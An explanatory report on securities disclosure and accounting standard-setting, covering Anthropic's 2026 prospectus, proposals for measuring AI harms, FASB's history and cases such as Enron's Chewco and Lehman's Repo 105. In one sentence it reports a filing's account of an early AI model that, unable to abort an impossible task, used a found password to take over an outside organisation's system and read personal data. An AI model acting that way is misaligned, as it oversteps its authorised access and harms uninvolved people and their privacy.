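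Evidence is mixed on whether frequent reporting encourages short-term thinking. Arthur Kraft, Rahul Vashishtha and Mohan Venkatachalam found in *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (2018) that American companies that began to report more often between 1950 and 1970 invested less afterwards. Britain required quarterly updates from 2007 and dropped the requirement in 2014. Robert Pozen, Suresh Nallareddy and Shivaram Rajgopal found that introducing the updates had no clear effect on investment, and that fewer than a tenth of companies had stopped issuing them by the end of 2015. But the British updates could be brief and consist mostly of words rather than figures, so they are a weaker test of how full quarterly reports affect managers.

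The reporting interval matters for a fast-growing AI company. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, then grew by less than 50% in the third. With only half-yearly figures, investors would have seen revenue of $16.3 billion for January to June and would not have learned of the slowdown until the annual report in 2027.

*200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026), from a campaign group, says that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, has attributed the many hostile letters to "a misunderstanding". The proposal was still pending in late November.

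### What Anthropic's prospectus made public

Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 gave the public its first full view of a leading AI developer's finances. Revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. In early 2025 the company spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar it earned; by the second quarter of 2026, that had fallen to 48 cents.

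The accounts also show why readers need several statements that agree with each other. Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, yet its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used. Parekh traces $72.4 billion of the loss to convertible notes and similar instruments, which are roughly loans that the lender can exchange for shares. As investors valued Anthropic more highly, the shares it would have to hand over became more valuable too, and accountants record that increase as a loss. A reader who saw only the profit figure might have thought the company was collapsing.

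An amendment a week later added third-quarter figures and put Anthropic's spending commitments at $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing. That is about 27 times its revenue for the first nine months of the year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) gives the breakdown. About half falls due by 2030 and almost all the rest between 2031 and 2045. About $213.8 billion belongs to contracts that Anthropic can end or that depend on conditions not yet met. The total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion under contracts with no fixed amount. GAAP generally keeps future purchases, and leases that have not begun, off the balance sheet, so someone who read only the balance sheet would miss most of these commitments.

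Buyers could also see who would control the company. Anthropic disclosed that a single Class F share, held by a company its seven co-founders formed, carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters. The public bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each, and could not outvote the founders even by voting together. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the directors. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

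Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, reports that risk factors, the section that warns buyers what could go wrong, fill about 69,800 of the prospectus's 240,000 words. The section covers catastrophes, lost jobs and rogue agents as financial risks to Anthropic. Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School who keeps a register of harms from AI, found one passing mention of people relying too much on AI and none of people losing their skills. Mowshowitz found that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly.

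These omissions do not necessarily break any rule. Under *Basic*, magnitude means magnitude for the company, so harm to strangers matters only if it leads to a lawsuit, a fine, lost customers or a new law. Suppose an AI system causes $1 billion of harm, spread over millions of people who cannot prove what caused it. The developer may never pay anything, and its lawyers could reasonably advise that it does not need to tell investors.

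Anthropic has a wider duty in principle, because it is a public benefit corporation and Delaware law requires such companies to report periodically on how they have served the people their conduct affects. Chakravorti objects that Anthropic's disclosures on this describe its efforts and not the results. He proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement", which would cover, for instance, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

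### Using investors' filings for other purposes

Congress has tried to make securities filings serve people other than investors. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 told the SEC to write a rule on conflict minerals. Under the rule, a company whose products need tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold must ask whether the metal came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or a neighbouring country, where armed groups were funding themselves from the mines. The SEC expected companies to spend $3 billion to $4 billion initially to comply. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated that about two-thirds of the companies that filed the first reports, in 2014, could not determine where their minerals came from.

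The rule also required companies to list products that had "not been found to be" free of conflict minerals. Manufacturers sued, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2014, and again in 2015, that this requirement violated their freedom of speech. The majority objected that it would force a company to tell consumers its goods were ethically tainted. The court left in place the duty to investigate and file a report. An AI law would probably be safer from such a challenge if it required developers to publish how many outside systems their models had broken into rather than to label a model dangerous.

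The SEC's climate rule stayed closer to investors' interests. In March 2024 the commission required large listed companies to report the greenhouse gases from their own operations and purchased energy, but only if these were material. It had already dropped a plan to include emissions by suppliers and customers, but opponents still sued. The SEC suspended the rule within a month of adopting it, and it has never taken effect. Under new leadership, the commission stopped defending the rule in March 2025.

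Greenhouse gas emissions can be measured in a common unit. The usual estimate is that a tonne of methane warms the planet about 28 times as much over a century as a tonne of carbon dioxide. A company can therefore add the methane from a gas pipeline to the carbon dioxide from a cement works and compare the total with a competitor's. Nobody has a similar conversion rate for harms caused by AI systems, such as a wrongly refused loan and a stolen password.

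### Counting what an AI system does

Reporting in money, the obvious common unit, can miss the harm. *How to analyze 1,503,894 words in 22 minutes* (van Ess, 2026), published on the day of the filing, reports Anthropic's estimate that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its rules. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of the $33.2 billion in revenue later published in Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Investors can use the figure to judge how much income stricter enforcement would cost. But a criminal who uses a $20 subscription to plan an attack adds only $20 to it, while a company that breaks a minor term of a large contract may add millions.

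Van Ess also found a passage about an early model that could not abort an impossible task. The model used a password it had found to take over an outside organisation's system, and it read someone's personal information. A reader learns more from this passage than from the percentage, but cannot add the incident to others or use it to tell whether the company's models are getting better or worse.

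Other measures have their own weaknesses:

| Possible measure | Use | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions an AI system makes | Shows how much work the organisation has handed over | A corrected spelling and a refused mortgage each count as one |
| Computation used in training | Allows rough comparison of models' scale | Does not describe conduct |
| Incidents | Can show a trend within one organisation | Rises when staff look harder |
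| Share of decisions that reviewers reverse | Compares organisations with similar cases | Depends on which cases reviewers pick |
| Compensation paid | Adds up across all kinds of harm | Omits victims who never claim |

Suppose two lenders each let AI agents decide a million applications. The first lender's staff check a random sample of 100,000 decisions and report 2,000 wrong refusals. The second lender's staff check a random sample of 10,000 and report 500. The error rates are 2 per cent and 5 per cent, so the second lender probably made more than twice as many mistakes, even though it reported fewer. If the law required only the raw count, lenders could report fewer mistakes by checking fewer decisions.

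Records of conduct also lack the second entry used in double-entry bookkeeping. If a lender deletes the record of a loan it wrongly refused, its books still balance. Outside records could replace part of this check. A credit bureau logs each enquiry a lender makes, so an auditor could compare that log with the lender's files. This would not work for actions that leave no trace elsewhere.

In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose using materiality to decide what companies must report about AI, which avoids the need for a new unit. A listed company would report any AI incident with a material effect on its business on Form 8-K. Since 2023, companies have had to report material cyberattacks on the same form, within four business days of judging them material. A new section of the annual report would describe where the company uses AI, who is responsible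 for it and which outside models it depends on. A change of model would not trigger a report by itself, but a model failure that mispriced loans could. They prefer materiality to arbitrary technical thresholds because courts, boards and investors already understand it.

To show the need for a dedicated item, Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 Form 8-K filings on AI by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. Most concerned business deals and financial matters, and few dealt with risks or safety. Of the filings that an AI model could read, it classified two-thirds as positive in tone. Large technology companies filed very few; Amazon filed 14 and Nvidia 11. Strauss and colleagues therefore argue for an annual section as well, since Form 8-K alone would yield little about the companies that matter most.

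The small numbers may also be a sign of a flaw in the proposal. The larger a company is, the larger an incident must be before its investors care. An AI failure that costs $50 million would equal half the annual profit of a lender that earns $100 million, but only 0.3 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in one quarter. The SEC staff's other factors might still make it material, for example if managers had covered up a crime. Otherwise, the developers whose systems reach the most people would have the fewest incidents to report.

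Outsiders may get more use from the proposal's list of warning signs, which companies would monitor internally to decide whether something had become material. The list includes loan approval and refusal rates, fraud detection and the rate of harmful outputs. An organisation could publish these figures every quarter, whether or not its investors cared. But to make two lenders comparable, both would have to define a refusal the same way, including whether it covers an applicant who gave up halfway through a conversation with an AI agent.

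## Who writes the accounting standards

In the early 1930s, American companies lacked even a common definition of profit. Congress gave the SEC the power to set accounting standards, but the SEC has left most of that work to private bodies. The accounting profession ran the first two, and the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) took over in 1973.

### The choice of 1938

The Securities Exchange Act allowed the SEC to prescribe how companies value their assets, calculate depreciation and consolidate their accounts. According to Zeff's *Evolution of U.S. Regulation and the Standard-Setting Process for Financial Reporting* (2021), George May, the senior partner of Price Waterhouse, had been trying to head off a government takeover of accounting since 1926. In 1932 a committee under May told the New York Stock Exchange that, within quite wide limits, it mattered little which method a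 company used, as long as investors knew the method and the company kept to it. Under that approach, Insull's shareholders would have known how Middle West calculated depreciation, but not what its profit would have been under another company's method.

At first, when the SEC disliked a company's accounting method, it often let the company explain the method in a note and leave the figures unchanged. The SEC could have written its own accounting rules, but its chief accountant, Carman Blough, argued that it had neither the time nor the resources, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Substantial Authoritative Support*.

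The commissioners reached a compromise in April 1938, by a narrow vote according to Zeff's *Evolution of US Generally Accepted Accounting Principles (GAAP) 1929-2004*. They announced that they would presume accounts to be misleading if the accounting methods lacked "substantial authoritative support", whatever the notes disclosed. If a method had such support but the SEC disagreed with it, disclosure in a note would be enough, unless the SEC had already published its objection.

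This left open whose support counted. The American Institute of Accountants, a national professional body, responded by enlarging its Committee on Accounting Procedure and letting it issue rulings without a vote of the membership. According to the SEC Historical Society's *The Partnership is Encouraged*, the arrangement saved the SEC money and let someone else face the initial criticism of controversial standards.

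The SEC kept the legal power to overrule the accountants. Charles Horngren, a professor who served on the committee's successor, compared the SEC to top management and his own group to lower management. He complained that the lower managers did "an enormous amount of work for no salary" and got the blame for timidity when they could not count on the SEC's support. The SEC's chief accountant at the time replied that the relationship was a partnership.

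### Three standard-setters

| | Committee on Accounting Procedure | Accounting Principles Board | FASB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Period | 1939–1959 | 1959–1973 | Since 1973 |
| Members | About 20, part-time | 18 to 21, part-time | Usually seven, full-time |
| Chosen by | The accountants' institute | The accountants' institute | A separate foundation |
| Funding | The institute | The institute | Donations and sales of publications, then mainly a compulsory fee |
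| Procedure | Mostly private | Public hearings only in its last years | Published drafts, public comments and open meetings |

Some histories date the first committee to 1938 and others to 1939. The institute already had a small committee of that name, which it enlarged after the SEC's 1938 announcement. The committee began issuing bulletins in 1939, so 1939 is the better date for when it started setting standards.

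The committee often allowed several methods where companies already used several. Zeff (2001) notes in *Work of the Special Committee on Research Program* that critics complained it could not agree on the hardest problems, such as how to account for changing prices. The Accounting Principles Board was supposed to do better by relying on research, but many of its members were still partners in firms that audited the companies affected.

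In 1971 the institute asked a group under Francis Wheat, a former SEC commissioner, to study the problem. The Wheat report of March 1972 recommended a board of seven full-time, salaried members, with a separate foundation to appoint them and raise the money. The institute agreed within weeks, and FASB took over in July 1973. That December the SEC said it would regard any practice contrary to a FASB standard as lacking authoritative support.

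FASB still depended on donors. Accounting firms had pledged $10 million of the $15 million it expected to need for its first five years, and companies also gave money, so those who had to follow the standards could threaten to stop funding the board. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 replaced the donations with a compulsory fee that listed companies pay in proportion to their market value. In 2024, 8,706 companies paid $42.9 million, an average of about $4,900, according to the trade publication CFO Dive. The SEC's *Order Regarding Review of Financial Accounting Standards Board (“FASB”) Accounting Support Fee* (2025) records that FASB no longer accepts contributions from the accounting profession.

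The same Act set conditions for a private standard-setter, including that it decide promptly by majority vote and that most of its trustees come from outside the audit firms. When the SEC (2003) recognised FASB under the Act, it asked to be consulted on appointments but said it would not dictate the outcome of particular projects.

### The investment tax credit, 1962–1971

In 1962 Congress gave companies that bought new equipment a credit against their income tax. Suppose a company buys a $1 million machine that will last ten years. A 7 per cent credit cuts its tax bill by $70,000, and the accountants have to decide when to count this as profit:

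| Method | Added to profit in year 1 | Added in each of years 2 to 10 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taken at once | $70,000 | $0 | $70,000 |
| Spread over ten years | $7,000 | $7,000 | $70,000 |

If the company would otherwise have earned $200,000 in the first year, it reports $270,000 under one method and $207,000 under the other, even though the machine and the cash are the same.

The Accounting Principles Board chose to spread the credit. Companies and government officials protested that this would weaken the incentive to invest. Four board members from the eight largest audit firms dissented, and three of them said their firms would not follow the ruling. In January 1963, a month after the ruling, the SEC announced that it would accept either method, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Investment Credit Fiasco*. The board gave way in 1964. Leonard Spacek, the head of Arthur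 Andersen, objected that neither the board nor the SEC had expressed any concern for the investor.

The board tried again in 1967 and 1971. The SEC had promised to support the 1971 attempt, but Congress passed a law that let every company choose its own method.

### Oil and gas, 1977–1978

After the 1973 oil crisis, Congress wanted comparable figures on energy producers and told the SEC to make sure suitable accounting rules existed. It allowed the SEC to rely on FASB.

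Suppose a company drills ten wells for $1 million each and finds oil in two. Under the "successful efforts" method, it deducts the $8 million spent on dry wells from profit immediately. Under "full cost", it treats the whole $10 million as the cost of finding the oil and deducts that cost gradually as it sells the oil. Shell used successful efforts and the much smaller Houston Oil and Minerals used full cost, according to a report to Congress by Staats, then the government's chief auditor.

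In December 1977 FASB required all oil and gas producers to use successful efforts. Small producers said this would make their profits lower and more erratic, and so make it harder to raise money for exploration. They won support in Congress, the Department of Energy and the Federal Trade Commission. The SEC overruled FASB in August 1978 and allowed both methods, as the SEC Historical Society's *Oil and Gas* recounts. It also proposed a third method, based on the value of the oil in the ground, but never replaced the other two with it. Companies can still choose between them, but must now publish more information about their reserves.

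### Stock options, 1993–2004

A stock option gives an employee the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. If a share costs $50 today, an option to buy it for $50 at any time in the next ten years might be worth $15. A company that gave its staff a million such options was paying them about $15 million, but under a 1972 rule it usually recorded no cost, because an employee could not make a profit by using the option on the day it was granted.

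In June 1993 FASB proposed that companies deduct the estimated value of stock options from profit. Technology companies, which relied heavily on options, campaigned against it. The Senate voted 88 to 9 in May 1994 for a resolution condemning the proposal, and Senator Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill that would have made every FASB standard subject to a vote by the SEC. Arthur Levitt, the SEC's chairman, urged FASB to retreat, which he later called his biggest mistake in the job. The standard FASB issued in 1995 let companies disclose the cost in a note instead of deducting it from profit.

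FASB reopened the question of whether companies must deduct the cost of stock options from their profits in March 2003, after Enron's collapse. By then several large companies had begun deducting it voluntarily, and the International Accounting Standards Board, which writes the standards used in most other countries, had proposed making the deduction compulsory. The international board adopted that requirement in February 2004. In July 2004 the House of Representatives voted 312 to 111 to limit the deduction mainly to options held by a company's five best-paid executives. The Senate did not take up the bill, and FASB issued its standard that December.

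### Bank losses, 2009

During the financial crisis, banks held mortgage-backed securities whose market prices had collapsed. Accounting rules required them to report many of these at fair value, roughly the price they could get in an orderly sale. Banks argued that the few remaining sales were forced and that the rules made healthy banks look insolvent. Many investors replied that the banks did not want to admit their losses.

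At a hearing on 12 March 2009, members of a House subcommittee told FASB's chairman, Robert Herz, to change the rules quickly or Congress would. FASB published proposals five days later, allowed about two weeks for comments and approved the changes on 2 April. One change gave banks more room to disregard prices from distressed sales. Under another, if a bank did not intend to sell a debt security and probably would not have to, only the loss from expected missed payments reduced its profit. Suppose a bank had paid $100 for a bond that now sold for $60, and expected to lose $10 in missed payments. Previously, it would have deducted $40 from profit once it judged the fall to be more than temporary. Under the new rule, it deducted $10, and the other $30 reduced the owners' stake without appearing in profit.

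The lower price still appeared on the balance sheet, so FASB had not abandoned fair value. But it changed how much of the loss reached net income, the figure most readers look at first, and it did so on a timetable set by politicians.

### Whose interests the standards serve

In one view, companies and their auditors capture the standard-setter, so that it serves them rather than the people who read the accounts. Ross Watts and Jerold Zimmerman supplied some of the early evidence in *Towards a Positive Theory of the Determination of Accounting Standards* (1978). They examined companies' submissions to FASB on a proposal to adjust accounts for inflation. Large companies tended to support the proposal if it would lower their reported profits. Watts and Zimmerman attributed this to the taxes and regulation that high profits attract. Karthik Ramanna argued in *Political Standards* (2015) that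 accounting is especially open to capture because few people outside the affected companies understand the details or have much reason to fight over them.

Capture fits the way companies lobbied in all four fights, but it does not explain why the boards proposed standards that so many companies disliked. Ramanna's version avoids this objection, because a company that gets its way in a technical discussion never needs to appeal to Congress. Famous fights are therefore a poor sample for testing Ramanna's version, as are the 35 cases of lobbying from the 1940s onwards that Zeff (2025) collected in *Political Lobbying on Accounting Standards in the U.S., in the U.K*.

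Auditors may also want more disclosure than investors need, because they earn fees for checking it. Ho reports in *SEC Chair Criticizes Accounting Firms for Pushing Rules Driven by ‘Self-Interest’* that SEC chairman Paul Atkins accused accounting firms of this. The rules he was referring to appeared to include the abandoned climate disclosures.

Defenders of FASB put more weight on procedure. They argue that the losers should be more willing to accept a decision if the board publishes its drafts, hears objections and explains its reasons. The record only partly supports this. FASB held hearings on oil and gas before it issued its standard, but the small producers still lobbied Washington. Thousands of people wrote to oppose the stock-option standard of 2004, and they kept fighting it after FASB had read their letters. Procedure may have done more to protect the board against demands for a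 quick concession. In 2009, FASB allowed only two weeks for comments, which left investors little time to organise against the banks.

A different view is that Congress should intervene when a standard has large effects on jobs, investment or the stability of banks, because voters cannot remove a member of FASB. On this view, the result should reflect more than the wishes of the companies concerned. The tax credit and the banking crisis did raise real questions of public policy, but Congress could have given companies a larger credit, or let regulators relax bank capital requirements, without changing what investors were told. In the stock-option fight of 1994, the senators were mostly backing an organised industry against investors who had no comparable campaign. Ten years later, after Enron, voters were angry about misleading accounts and the Senate left FASB alone.

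### New pressure on FASB

The compulsory fee was meant to keep Congress away from FASB's budget, and under Section 109 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, it does not make the board subject to the process by which Congress approves public spending. In July 2025 House Republicans proposed getting around this protection through the SEC, which must review the fee each year and depends on Congress for its own funding. Their spending proposal, quoted in Accounting Today's *House Republicans propose to withhold funds from FASB*, would bar the SEC from using its funds to review or approve FASB's budget until the board withdrew a standard on income tax.

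The standard, issued in December 2023, requires companies to show where they pay tax. A company that pays $100 million in total must name each country or state that receives at least $5 million. Opponents said this would reveal American companies' tax strategies to foreign competitors. The spending law that President Trump signed in November 2025 left the provision out, and FASB kept the standard. Its chairman, Richard Jones, said companies would use it in their 2025 accounts, CFO Dive reported.

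The SEC itself has since asked for changes. When it proposed half-yearly reporting in May 2026, Atkins called on FASB to consider amending its standards so that companies would not have to disclose immaterial information between annual reports. Jones called it "a fair question" whether those requirements should change, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Draws Accounting Board Into Semiannual Reporting Plan* (2026). By July he was planning for the likelihood of half-yearly reports, according to Cohn's *FASB chair plans for new standards, semiannual reporting* (2026).

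FASB may also find it harder to rely on the SEC for protection from the White House. In June 2026 the Supreme Court expanded the president's power to fire officials at agencies that had long operated independently (Stohr 2026, *Supreme Court expands president's power to fire officials*). If the ruling applies to the SEC, a president who dislikes an accounting standard could pressure the commissioners, who have the power to overrule it.

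### When a private standard-setter can hold its ground

A board with full-time members can more easily reach a decision that companies dislike. On the Accounting Principles Board, a partner who voted against clients' wishes had to go back to work for them, whereas FASB's members give up their former jobs. Having full-time members did not save FASB's oil and gas standard, however, once the SEC opposed it.

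Independent funding removes one threat, but how much it matters is harder to judge. FASB won on stock options after the fee replaced donations, but Enron had changed the politics at the same time. FASB had also won an earlier fight, without the fee, over a standard on derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Banks appealed to Congress against the standard in 1997, but FASB, this time with Levitt's support, issued it in 1998. In 2009 FASB gave way even though it had the fee.

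The SEC's support seems to have mattered more than public procedure. FASB lost on oil and gas when the SEC overruled it, and on stock options when SEC chairman Levitt advised it to retreat. It won on derivatives, and on stock options in 2004, with the SEC's support. Even that support was not enough in 1971, when Congress changed the law. A public procedure cannot stop Congress, but it gives investors time to object and makes a retreat visible.

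A body that defined what counts as a refused loan for AI-driven lenders would face the problem accounting standard setters faced in 1938, because many of the people who understand the systems work for companies that build or use them. It could hire some of them full-time, charge every lender a fee and publish its drafts. It would also need a regulator willing to treat a lender's refusal rate as misleading if the lender calculated it using its own definition.

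## Detailed rules or general principles

Accounting standard-setters must decide how much to leave to the people who apply their standards. They can write a principle, which sets an aim and lets the company and its auditor work out how to meet it, or a detailed rule, which specifies the accounting treatment in advance, often with a clear cutoff.

American accounting has used both general principles and detailed rules. Until 1995 a company had to record a loss once a factory had become "impaired", but no standard explained how to tell when that had happened. Two companies with identical idle factories could report different profits, and each could defend its figure. The 1976 standard on leases set percentage thresholds instead. Companies with the same lease would report it the same way, and an accountant who faced a lawsuit could show the court the calculation. One participant in the debate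 said of such rules, "You know where lines are" (Accounting Today, *Profession Weighs in on SEC Endorsement of Principles-based Standards*, 2003). Knowing where the lines are also helps anyone who wants to stay on one side of them.

### The 90 per cent lease

A company that rents a machine for most of the machine's working life is in much the same position as one that borrows money to buy it. Under the 1976 standard, a lease therefore counted as debt if the company would end up owning the machine, could buy it cheaply at the end of the lease, rented it for at least 75 per cent of its expected life, or owed payments with a present value of at least 90 per cent of the machine's value. Present value is the sum that would cover the future payments if it earned interest in the meantime.

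Take a $10 million machine that should last ten years. A company rents it for seven, which is 70 per cent of its life, and pays at the end of each year. At 8 per cent interest, a difference of $10,000 a year decides the treatment:

| | Lease A | Lease B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annual payment | $1,720,000 | $1,730,000 |
| Present value of all payments | $8.95 million | $9.01 million |
| Share of the machine's value | 89.5% | 90.1% |
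| Debt on the balance sheet | None | $9.01 million |

Under Lease A, the company reported the yearly rent as a cost and listed the future payments in a note. Leasing firms designed contracts to fall just below the threshold, and each attempt to close a gap made the standard longer. By 2003 it had grown to 16 FASB statements and interpretations, nine technical bulletins and more than 30 task force rulings, according to SEC staff. In 2005 the staff estimated that American public companies owed about $1.25 trillion in future lease payments that did not appear on their balance sheets.

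FASB's replacement took effect in 2019 for listed companies, which now record a debt, and a matching right to use the asset, for almost every lease longer than a year. Both leases in the table would therefore appear on the balance sheet. Walgreens, which rents most of its drugstores, added more than $20 billion to its balance sheet. FASB still divides leases into two classes, which affects how companies charge the cost against profit, and its guidance accepts thresholds of 75 and 90 per cent as a reasonable way to separate them. But the classification matters far less now that companies record a debt for both classes.

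Companies that want to report less lease debt now focus on the length of the lease. A company counts optional extensions only if it is "reasonably certain" to use them. At 8 per cent interest, a ten-year lease at $1 million a year puts a $6.7 million liability on the balance sheet. A two-year lease with options to renew for eight more puts only $1.8 million there, unless the company concedes that it is reasonably certain to renew.

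### Enron's three per cent

A company can also keep debt off its balance sheet by having another entity borrow the money. Enron did this with special-purpose entities, which are companies, partnerships or trusts with a narrow task. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), the inquiry by a committee of Enron's directors, describes two conditions under which a company in the 1990s could leave such an entity out of its consolidated accounts. An independent owner had to control the entity and had to invest at least 3 per cent of the entity's capital, keeping that money at risk. SEC staff had called 3 per cent a minimum and said the right level depended on the circumstances, but companies could easily treat it as a target.

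Enron used an entity called Chewco to keep the debts of an investment partnership, JEDI, off its balance sheet:

1. In 1993 Enron put $250 million of its own shares into JEDI, and CalPERS, a Californian public pension fund, put in $250 million of cash. They controlled JEDI jointly, so Enron did not consolidate it.
2. In 1997 Enron arranged to buy CalPERS out for $383 million. Without a new independent partner, it would have had to add JEDI's debts to its own.
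3. Michael Kopper, an Enron employee who reported to the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, formed Chewco with Enron's help to take over the stake.
4. Chewco borrowed $240 million from Barclays, with Enron's guarantee, and $132 million from JEDI itself. That left $11.5 million, or 3 per cent, for outside investors to provide.
5. Enron found no outside investors. Kopper put in about $125,000, and Barclays supplied the other $11.4 million through two shell companies. The documents described the interest as "yield", so that Barclays could treat the money as a loan while Enron treated it as an owner's investment.
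6. Barclays demanded security, so JEDI paid $6.6 million in cash into reserve accounts that the shell companies pledged to the bank.

The cash reserve ruined the scheme. Barclays could not lose money that the reserve already covered, so at most $4.9 million was at risk, about 1.3 per cent of Chewco's capital. Enron should have consolidated Chewco and JEDI from the start. It did so only in November 2001, when it corrected its earlier accounts (in millions of dollars):

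| Year | Profit first reported | Reduction from Chewco and JEDI | Debt added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1997 | 105 | 28 | 711 |
| 1998 | 703 | 133 | 561 |
| 1999 | 893 | 153 | 685 |
| 2000 | 979 | 91 | 628 |

Enron filed for bankruptcy less than a month after announcing the corrections. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had reviewed the deal in 1997 but later said it had not known about the cash reserve.

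Chewco broke the rule, but better enforcement would not necessarily have put its debt on Enron's balance sheet. If an unrelated investor had put in only $11.5 million of its own money and taken control, Enron could lawfully have kept about $700 million of debt off its balance sheet.

A later set of entities, the Raptors, was supposed to protect Enron against losses on its investments. Enron funded them mainly with its own shares, and a partnership run by Fastow supplied the outside equity. The protection was worthless if Enron's shares and the investments fell together, as happened in late 2000. Powers and colleagues found that the Raptors accounted for more than 80 per cent of Enron's reported pre-tax profit for the second half of that year.

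In 2003 FASB raised the presumed minimum to 10 per cent and required whoever bore most of an entity's expected losses to consolidate it. Banks got around that calculation too, by selling the riskiest slice to an outsider. In 2009 FASB replaced the calculation with a test that relies on judgement. Meta has since had to apply that test to a data centre.

### Lehman's quarter ends

In 2007 investors and rating agencies were pressing investment banks to reduce their leverage, the ratio of a bank's assets to its shareholders' money. Lehman Brothers held property loans that it could not sell without large losses, so it used its accounting for short-term borrowing to lower the reported ratio.

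Banks often borrow through a repo, in which they hand over bonds for cash and agree to buy them back a few days later. Accountants normally treat this as a loan, so the bonds stay on the bank's balance sheet and the bank also records a debt. The Wharton professor Brian Bushee traced Lehman's method of avoiding this treatment to a standard called FAS 140, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Under FAS 140, a repo was a loan only if the bank kept effective control of the bonds, which depended partly on whether it had received enough cash to buy replacements. FASB had indicated that cash worth 98 per cent of the bonds was clearly enough. In the transactions it called Repo 105, Lehman handed over at least $105 of bonds for every $100 of cash. The cash was therefore worth at most about 95 per cent of the bonds, and Lehman recorded the transactions as sales.

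Suppose a bank has $400 billion of assets and $20 billion of shareholders' equity, a leverage ratio of 20. Just before the quarter ends, it raises $50 billion by transferring bonds through Repo 105 and uses the cash to repay other debts. It reports $350 billion of assets and a leverage ratio of 17.5. A week later it borrows $50 billion to take the bonds back, and its leverage ratio returns to 20.

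Lehman reported "net leverage", which left out certain assets:

| Quarter end | Moved off the balance sheet | Net leverage reported | Net leverage without Repo 105 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

Lehman went bankrupt in September 2008. Anton Valukas, the examiner in the bankruptcy, told a Senate subcommittee that the transactions had no business purpose and cost more than ordinary borrowing (Valukas (2011), in *The Role of the Accounting Profession in Preventing Another Financial Crisis*). Lehman could not find an American law firm willing to say that they were true sales, so it ran them through its London subsidiary, relying on an opinion under English law. In its published accounts, Lehman never mentioned the transactions and said that it treated repos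 as borrowing.

Lehman's auditor held that if the accounting was technically correct, it did not matter whether Lehman was using it to manipulate leverage. Valukas did not decide whether Lehman had complied with FAS 140. He argued that accounts must also be fair, and that correct entries can still mislead when billions of dollars leave the balance sheet just before each report and return just after.

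International standards put more weight on who keeps the risks and rewards of an asset. Lehman had promised to buy the bonds back at a fixed price, so under those standards it would probably have had to record a loan. In 2011, FASB removed the test of whether the cash received was enough to buy replacement assets.

### Evidence on the two styles

After Enron, Congress told the SEC to study whether American accounting should rely more on principles. In a July 2003 report, the SEC staff argued that bright-line rules often produce only an illusion of comparability. They gave the example of an old standard on mergers, under which a company that bought 90 per cent of another with its own shares might qualify for a favourable accounting method, but one that bought 89 per cent could not. In their illustration, the same acquired business added $300 to yearly income under the favourable method and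 $200 under the other, although the cash was the same.

The staff also rejected principles without guidance, such as the old requirement on impaired factories. They recommended "objectives-oriented" standards. Each would state its purpose and give enough guidance for companies to apply it consistently, with few exceptions and no percentage tests. Managers would be responsible for meeting the purpose, and auditors for checking that they had. The staff thought the benefits would justify the costs but acknowledged that nobody could test this before trying the standards.

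Auditors' experience supports part of the case. Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002), in *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions*, asked 253 auditors at one large firm about clients who seemed to be steering their profits towards a desired figure. The auditors described 515 attempts and had required corrections in 44 per cent of them. Managers tended to design transactions around precise standards and to rely more on convenient judgements when standards were vague. Auditors were less likely to demand a correction in both situations, so the survey gives as much reason to worry about vague principles as about precise rules. It also leaves out attempts the auditors didn't notice.

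Experiments give principles stronger support. In *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011) asked chief financial officers to decide how to report a lease. Those who applied a less precise standard were less likely to choose an aggressive treatment and agreed with one another more. The greater agreement counts against the argument that rules make reports more comparable. One limitation is that no participant's bonus or bank loan depended on the decision.

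### Why accountants keep asking for rules

Many accountants reply that principles work only if auditors are strong. An auditor can point to the text of a rule, but when applying a principle has only their own judgement to set against that of the client, who pays the fee. The SEC's staff partly accepted this, since they expected their proposal to bring smaller benefits without the other reforms of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened the supervision of auditors. Wan, Drum and Liu (2022), in *The Relationship between Principles-based Accounting Rules and Audit Fees*, found that auditors charge less when a company's standards are more principles-based, and that the saving is larger at well-governed companies and after the Act. This is consistent with the idea that principles need good oversight, though lower fees do not prove that the accounts are better.

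Lawsuits push in the same direction. If a court may later decide that an honest judgement was wrong, companies and auditors will ask for a precise answer in advance, and each such request can turn a principle back into a rule. Dain Donelson, John McInnis and Richard Mergenthaler found in *Rules-Based Accounting Standards and Litigation* (2012) that companies were less likely to be sued over errors when the standard was more detailed.

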